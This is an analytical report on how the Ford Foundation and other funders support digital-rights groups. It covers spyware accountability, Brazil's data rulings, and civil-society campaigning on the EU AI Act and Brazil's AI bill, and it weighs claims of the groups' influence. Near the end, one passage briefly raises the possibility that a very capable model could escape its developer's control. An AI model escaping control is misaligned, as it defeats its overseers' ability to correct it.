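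The pooled fund used Apple's contribution to launch the Spyware Accountability Initiative. Open Society Foundations, Okta for Good and Craig Newmark Philanthropies joined at the start, and Luminate, the Limelight Foundation and Google joined later. The Ford Foundation itself gave $500,000 for July 2023 to June 2025, a twentieth of Apple's pledge.

The first round, in 2023, came to more than $4 million for nearly two dozen organisations. The Ford Foundation's *Spyware Accountability Initiative, With Seed Funding From Apple and Leading Philanthropies* names 18 of them:

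- Access Now, Amnesty Tech and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which work globally;
- Citizen Lab in Canada;
- the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a law clinic at the University of California, Irvine, in the United States;
- Data Privacy Brasil, Hiperderecho in Peru, and R3D and SocialTIC in Mexico;
- Spaces for Change in Nigeria and Unwanted Witness in Uganda;
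- Epicenter.works, Lighthouse Reports, Media Defence and Red Line for Gulf in Europe, and the Media Diversity Institute in Armenia.

Ford says half of these first grants supported organisations in the Global South, but only six of the 18 named recipients are in Latin America or Africa. The claim could still be true if nearly all the unnamed recipients are in the South, and a group facing a hostile government might well prefer not to be named.

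A second round in 2024 added $3 million. By its 2025 call for proposals, the initiative had committed more than $7 million to over 40 organisations, an average of roughly $175,000 each, according to the Ford Foundation's *Spyware Accountability Initiative*. Apple alone had pledged more than that total. For 2025 the initiative expected to fund 10 to 20 proposals, at $50,000 to $200,000 each, and invited earlier recipients to apply for renewals.

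Ford has more power over this fund than its $500,000 suggests. Ford's *FAQ* for the initiative says donors have no decision-making power over grants, but Ford is a donor and members of Ford's leadership team make up the advisory board that recommends the grants. The New Venture Fund, the US charity that hosts the pooled fund, makes the final decisions. A separate technical council advises on strategy, and its members include Apple's head of security engineering, the director of Citizen Lab and a specialist from SocialTIC. Citizen Lab and SocialTIC have both received grants. It makes sense to ask leading experts for advice in a small field, but the FAQ mentions no rule requiring them to step aside when their own organisations apply.

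The initiative can pay for lawsuits, investigations and some advocacy, but US law prevents it from funding lobbying, so recipients must use other money to lobby for spyware laws. Ford says that researchers, advocates, lawyers and journalists working on spyware have prompted governments to make commitments against it. This is Ford's own assessment of the field as a whole, not of particular grants.

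### Brazil's ruling on telephone customers' data

In April 2020 Brazil's government issued an emergency measure that required phone companies to give IBGE, the national statistics agency, their customers' names, numbers and addresses. IBGE wanted the data so it could conduct its household surveys by phone during the pandemic. Critics objected that the measure covered nearly everyone with a phone and gave few guarantees about how IBGE would use and protect the data.

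The national bar association and four political parties challenged the measure in the Supreme Court. Justice Rosa Weber suspended it within days, and on 7 May the full court upheld the suspension by ten votes to one. The court also recognised data protection as a constitutional right, although Brazil's general data protection law had not yet come into force and the constitution did not mention data protection by name.

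Data Privacy Brasil took part as an *amicus curiae*, a non-litigant that offers arguments to the court. Its participation doesn't show that it changed the outcome. The bar association and the parties had brought the case, and the ten-to-one majority suggests that the court needed little persuading.

The link to Ford is even weaker. Ford's grant to Data Privacy Brazil Ltd., which is closely related to the research association that took part in the case, began in the same month as the emergency measure but was for work with public defenders. Ford's general support for the association itself began almost two years after the ruling. Ford may have helped to build expertise that the association used in court, but calling the ruling a result of Ford's funding would overstate the connection.

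### SMEX and online content in Arabic

SMEX, the Lebanese member of Ford's Digital Resilience Network, works on online rights in Arabic-speaking countries. People there often complain that platforms' moderation systems misread Arabic, especially its dialects, and remove legitimate posts. SMEX runs a help desk that raises such removals and account suspensions with the companies.

This work is hard to assess from outside. If a platform restores a post after SMEX complains, the author benefits, but the platform might have restored it after an ordinary appeal. A restored post also doesn't mean that the company has changed the rule or software that removed it. Crediting SMEX with a change in platform governance would require a published decision or a new policy that the company linked to SMEX's work.

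SMEX also contributed to a spyware investigation whose findings are easier for outsiders to check. According to CyberScoop, SMEX, Access Now and the security company Lookout linked a hacking campaign to spyware called ProSpy and to Bitter, a group with suspected ties to the Indian government. This is probably the campaign against two Egyptian journalists and government critics, Mostafa Al-A'sar and Ahmed Eltantawy, that Access Now's *Digital Security Helpline* page dates to April 2026. Because Lookout took part, the findings depend less on the two grantees.

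That investigation fits the grant's purpose, since the Ford Foundation listed threat intelligence among the members' work when it launched the network. SMEX's efforts to get posts restored fit less obviously, and it would be wrong to credit the grant for them without knowing how SMEX spent the money.

### Technical help for other groups

SocialTIC, another member of the network, has trained Mexican activists and journalists to recognise and resist digital threats since 2012. Its co-founder, Juan Casanueva, told the Ford Foundation that for years the group knew something was getting onto people's phones but could not diagnose it. International cooperation solved the problem by combining local groups' contacts and suspicions with Citizen Lab's forensic expertise. In October 2022, SocialTIC, R3D, Article 19 and Citizen Lab reported that spyware had targeted Mexican journalists and human rights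 defenders over several years.

Instituto Nupef in Brazil runs its own data centre and hosts websites for social movements, which makes the movements less dependent on commercial providers. It also works with Indigenous and Afro-Brazilian communities whose land is threatened by illegal miners and ranchers. People guarding the forest use radios and walkie-talkies to report threats to a central hub, which files online complaints with the authorities. Nupef teaches communities to install the equipment themselves so that they can maintain it.

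CIPESA, based in Uganda, runs security clinics at its annual forum on internet freedom in Africa. Before the 2023 forum, its specialists spent much of September travelling through Uganda, Kenya and Tanzania to advise organisations with little technical knowledge.

These accounts of Nupef and CIPESA come from an article by Ford that draws on interviews with the grantees and cites no independent evaluation. The services are concrete and plausibly help, but Ford describes thousands of kilometres travelled rather than results, such as how many of the organisations CIPESA visited had better security a year later.

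By the end of 2024, Access Now's own grants programme had made 415 grants in 68 countries, worth just over $10 million. Access Now says its recipients have influenced laws and helped to create legal precedents, but its ten-year summary doesn't identify the laws or cases.

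## How the grantees entered the debate on AI law

Digital rights groups came to AI law through data protection. Facial recognition systems process personal data when they measure a face and compare the measurements with a database. Software that flags benefit claims as possible fraud also processes personal data. When the European Commission proposed a general law on AI in April 2021, groups that had spent years on privacy law already had lawyers, contacts in Brussels and many of their arguments.

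EDRi's network started working on the law in 2020, according to EUbusiness (2023). Its Reclaim Your Face campaign and a similar one by Access Now opposed biometric mass surveillance, the large-scale tracking of people by their faces or other bodily traits.

Technology companies were arguing that emotion recognition, software that guesses feelings from faces or voices, helps autistic people. Access Now and EDRi took this claim to the European Disability Forum and the European Council of Autistic People, which doubted that the technology was needed or would work. The coalition then included the autistic group's views in its position on the new law, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *Impact report* (2023).

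### The European AI & Society Fund

The pooled fund in Brussels that launched in 2020 as the European AI Fund gave Ford a second way to fund Access Now and EDRi, which it also funded directly. Ford was not among the seven supporters that Alliance magazine listed at the launch, but it had joined by the time the fund announced its first grants, for work that began in 2021. The King Baudouin Foundation's *Strengthening the voice of civil society in debate on AI* names Ford among the supporters, and Access Now and EDRi among the 16 organisations that shared €1.55 million.

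Ford is still a member of the European AI & Society Fund. The Network of European Foundations, which hosts the Fund, lists Ford among the 18 partners in its update *State of Play* (2026). The Fund has a budget of €3.5 million for 2026. According to its *About Us* page, it has awarded €13.6 million across 27 countries since 2020, although in January 2026 it gave a higher total of €14.5 million.

The partner lists don't show how much each foundation contributes, but Ford has a role in the fund's decisions. According to the European AI & Society Fund, each partner sits on the steering committee and can join the working groups that select grantees.

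EDRi's latest grant from the European AI & Society Fund is €120,000 for 2026 and 2027, or €60,000 a year, which is less than half of what the Fund gave it in 2025. The Fund's *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations redirecting AI* does not list Access Now among the recipients.

Ford also backs Current AI, a partnership launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 to support public-interest AI, and Humanity AI, through which ten US foundations have committed $500 million to work on AI in American life (Almeida, 2026). EDRi's 2025 donor list does not include Current AI. Causeartist's (2026) incomplete list of the first Humanity AI grantees includes neither EDRi nor Access Now.

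### From the Commission's proposal to the AI Act

The Commission's 2021 draft already banned some police use of live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions. In *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* (2024), EDRi described this as a sign that lawmakers were listening to campaigners.

On 30 November 2021 EDRi and more than 100 other organisations published a joint list of demands, *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021). Nine groups, including EDRi and Access Now, drafted it, and six of the nine were in the Fund's first round of grantees. This is good evidence that the Fund helped to pay the people who wrote the demands. The European policy institute of Open Society, one of the Fund's donors, also signed the statement, so a donor and its grantees were openly campaigning for the same changes to a law.

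The European Parliament adopted much of the list. Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position* reported that Parliament approved its negotiating position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Parliament wanted to ban live biometric identification in public, predictive policing (using profiling, location or past offences to forecast crime), and emotion recognition by police, border guards, employers and schools. EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023) called the vote the Reclaim Your Face campaign's biggest achievement so far.

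Negotiations with the member states began that evening. The Fund gave the Centre for Democracy and Technology, another campaign group, an extra grant to help it reach national governments. The grant led to a roundtable hosted by Spain, which then held the presidency of the Council of the EU. The talks ended in December 2023 after a 36-hour session, and the Act became law in 2024.

In Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), the coalition then compared the text of the law with its demands. Staff of EDRi and Access Now were among the contributors, so the outcomes below rest largely on the campaigners' own reading of the law.

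| Issue | What the groups wanted | What the Act does |
|---|---|---|
| Remote biometric identification | A full ban in public places | Restricts live police use to listed purposes, such as finding suspects in certain serious crimes; allows retrospective use |
| Emotion recognition | A full ban | Bans it at work and in education, but not in policing or migration |
| Predictive policing | A full ban | Bans it in part |
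| Fundamental rights impact assessments | A duty on all users of high-risk systems to assess the effects and publish the results | Requires assessments, but without consulting affected people; exempts police and migration authorities from publishing summaries |
| Redress | Rights to an explanation and to go to court | Gives people a right to complain to a regulator and a limited right to an explanation; gives public interest groups no right to complain |
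| Migration | A ban on profiling and risk assessment | Contains no ban that meaningfully applies; gives large EU migration databases until 2030 to comply |
| National security | No blanket exemption | Exempts systems made or used solely for national security |

Migration was among the coalition's worst results, even though EDRi, Access Now and two other groups coordinated the #ProtectNotSurveil campaign, which mobilised 200 organisations and academics.

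The Act also lets EU companies export AI systems that they are banned from selling in the EU. Several of Ford's grantees in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East work against surveillance, so this gap may matter more to them than most items in the table.

### How much the groups changed

The European AI & Society Fund and its grantees make large claims about their influence. In the Fund's *Annual report 2023*, EDRi said that without the civil society coalition "there wouldn't be any of the achievements in the legislation". Guillermo Beltrà, the Fund's co-chair, wrote that European technology rules would have taken "a radically different form" without such groups. Both statements come from people who ran or funded the campaign. The Fund's earlier impact report has a similar weakness, because it summarises the grantees' own reports about themselves.

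The coalition claims to have persuaded lawmakers, and its best evidence is the fundamental rights impact assessment, in which an organisation examines how a high-risk AI system could affect people's rights before using it. The Commission's draft put most duties on the companies that supply AI systems. The coalition asked for duties on the organisations that use them, including these assessments and entries in a public database. Parliament supported the idea, and the final law included a version of both duties. This sequence fits the coalition's claim, but the EU's own Fundamental Rights Agency had recommended such assessments in 2020, so lawmakers could have got the idea elsewhere.

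The provision on the assessments has little substance. The European AI & Society Fund later gave the Danish Institute for Human Rights and a partner €60,000 to influence the Commission's template for them. The Fund's *New grantees start work to put social justice at the heart* described the provision as "relatively weak and amenable to a tick-box implementation approach", which is hard to reconcile with the "significant victories" the Fund had claimed in 2023.

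According to the Fund, Brando Benifei, one of the two members of Parliament who led work on the Act, acknowledged at public events that the groups' campaigns had helped to bring facial recognition into the negotiations. This is a modest claim. The Commission's draft already contained a partial ban before Parliament began work on it, and the final Act also contains a partial ban.

In June 2021, five months before the coalition's statement, the EU's data protection authorities jointly called for a ban on recognising faces and other human features in public places, and on most emotion recognition. That October, the European Parliament passed a resolution against police facial recognition in public. The campaigners had started in 2020, so they may have influenced both, but regulators and legislators had their own reasons to worry about mass surveillance.

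Campaigners could supply arguments for the ban on real-time biometric tracking, but the parties in Parliament decided whether to keep it. On the day of the June 2023 vote, the centre-right European People's Party tried and failed to let police use such tracking, according to The European Conservative's *Biometric Surveillance Ban Upheld as EU Parliament Adopts AI Act*.

The coalition blames heavy industry lobbying for one of its defeats, a filter that lets suppliers decide their own systems are not high-risk. This claim deserves the same caution as the coalition's account of its successes, because the evidence for both is mostly that a group asked for something and later got it.

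EDRi also claims a success after the law passed. In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines on the Act's bans, and EDRi says they incorporated its recommendations "to a large extent" and resolved some of its main criticisms, including the blanket exception for national security. I read this as a gain only in how the Act is interpreted. The guidelines are non-binding, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, and they cannot remove an exemption from the Act itself.

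### The Digital Omnibus

The groups soon had to defend what they had won. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Among other changes, it would delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months. Those rules were due to start applying in August 2026.

The Commission argues that simpler rules would cut costs and make European companies more competitive. It also defends the delay by pointing out that the technical standards companies are supposed to use to show that their systems comply were running late.

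EDRi replies that "simplification" is a euphemism for deregulation. It argues that the Commission increasingly judges laws by how easy they are for companies to follow rather than how well they protect people, and that the omnibus format leaves less time for democratic scrutiny. It says the EU should give new laws time and resources to work before reopening them.

When a draft leaked, EDRi mobilised more than 130 organisations against it. The Commission went ahead with "only minor improvements", according to EDRi. Meanwhile, the European AI & Society Fund paid an independent legal academic to identify the provisions most worth defending, according to its *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026).

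In May 2026 negotiators for Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal on the AI part of the package. They kept the delay but set fixed dates of December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The proposed changes to data protection law are in a separate bill.

The delay affects the grantees' clearest achievement, the duty to carry out fundamental rights impact assessments, because that duty applies only to high-risk systems. Under the new timetable, nobody has to carry one out until the end of 2027. The Commission's argument about standards is also weaker for these assessments than for manufacturers' duties, because a welfare office can ask whether its fraud software treats single mothers unfairly without waiting for an engineering standard.

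### Brazil's AI bill

In 2022 Brazil's Senate appointed a commission of 18 legal specialists to draft an AI law. The commission included Bruno Bioni, a founder of Data Privacy Brasil, a Ford grantee whose work on data protection the foundation had already supported. The Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, introduced the commission's text as Bill 2338 in May 2023.

Like the EU Act, the bill sorts AI systems by risk. It also gives people affected by automated decisions the right to an explanation and the right to challenge the result, both familiar from data protection law. The Brazilian Consumer Defense Institute, another Ford grantee, campaigned for the bill as part of Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital rights groups.

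Ford was more closely connected to the debate on AI law than to the 2020 ruling on telephone data. It was giving general support to Data Privacy Brasil's research association during most of the commission's work and when the Senate voted. But Bioni held only one of the commission's 18 seats, and the Senate chose the members.

The Senate passed the bill in December 2024, after removing from its list of high-risk systems the algorithms that social media platforms use to select content. That was a loss for groups working on platform governance. The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, where a special committee took it up in 2025. Any changes by the deputies would send it back to the Senate.

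### Risks from the most capable models

General-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, became an issue late in the debate on the EU Act. ChatGPT appeared a year after the coalition published its demands. Parliament's committees backed special rules for such models in May 2023, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release. The final law requires developers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce systemic risks. In the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* announcement of the December deal, Dragoş Tudorache, who led the work with Benifei, mentioned these rules first when describing what the Act does.

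The coalition put general-purpose models nearly last, and in its 2024 comparison it discussed only their energy use. EDRi now plans "a more comprehensive critique of generative AI", alongside work on AI's environmental impact and its use in policing and migration. The Fund is exploring new grant programmes on climate, labour and the social fabric. None of these plans mentions the possibility that a very capable model could help someone build a weapon or escape its developer's control.

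The groups' rights approach is open to the objection that it neglects the largest dangers. Impact assessments and complaints work best when an identifiable organisation uses a system on identifiable people. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital's network, there may be no responsible user to carry out an assessment and no decision for the patients to appeal.

The groups can answer that some harms are already happening. In their 2021 statement, they cited predictive policing that had led to over-policing of racialised communities, and fraud detection that had wrongly targeted poor neighbourhoods. With €3.5 million a year for the whole of Europe, the Fund can reasonably argue for concentrating on these harms and leaving catastrophic risk to funders that specialise in it. That argument is weaker for legislators, who have to deal with both.

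The two agendas sometimes overlap. The Future of Life Institute, best known for its warnings about catastrophic risks from AI, signed the 2021 statement. One of the statement's demands was a reliable way to add new kinds of system to the Act's risk categories, which would also help with dangers nobody foresaw in 2021. Both sides also have reason to dislike the national security exemption, since it excludes a model built solely for national security from the Act, however capable the model is.
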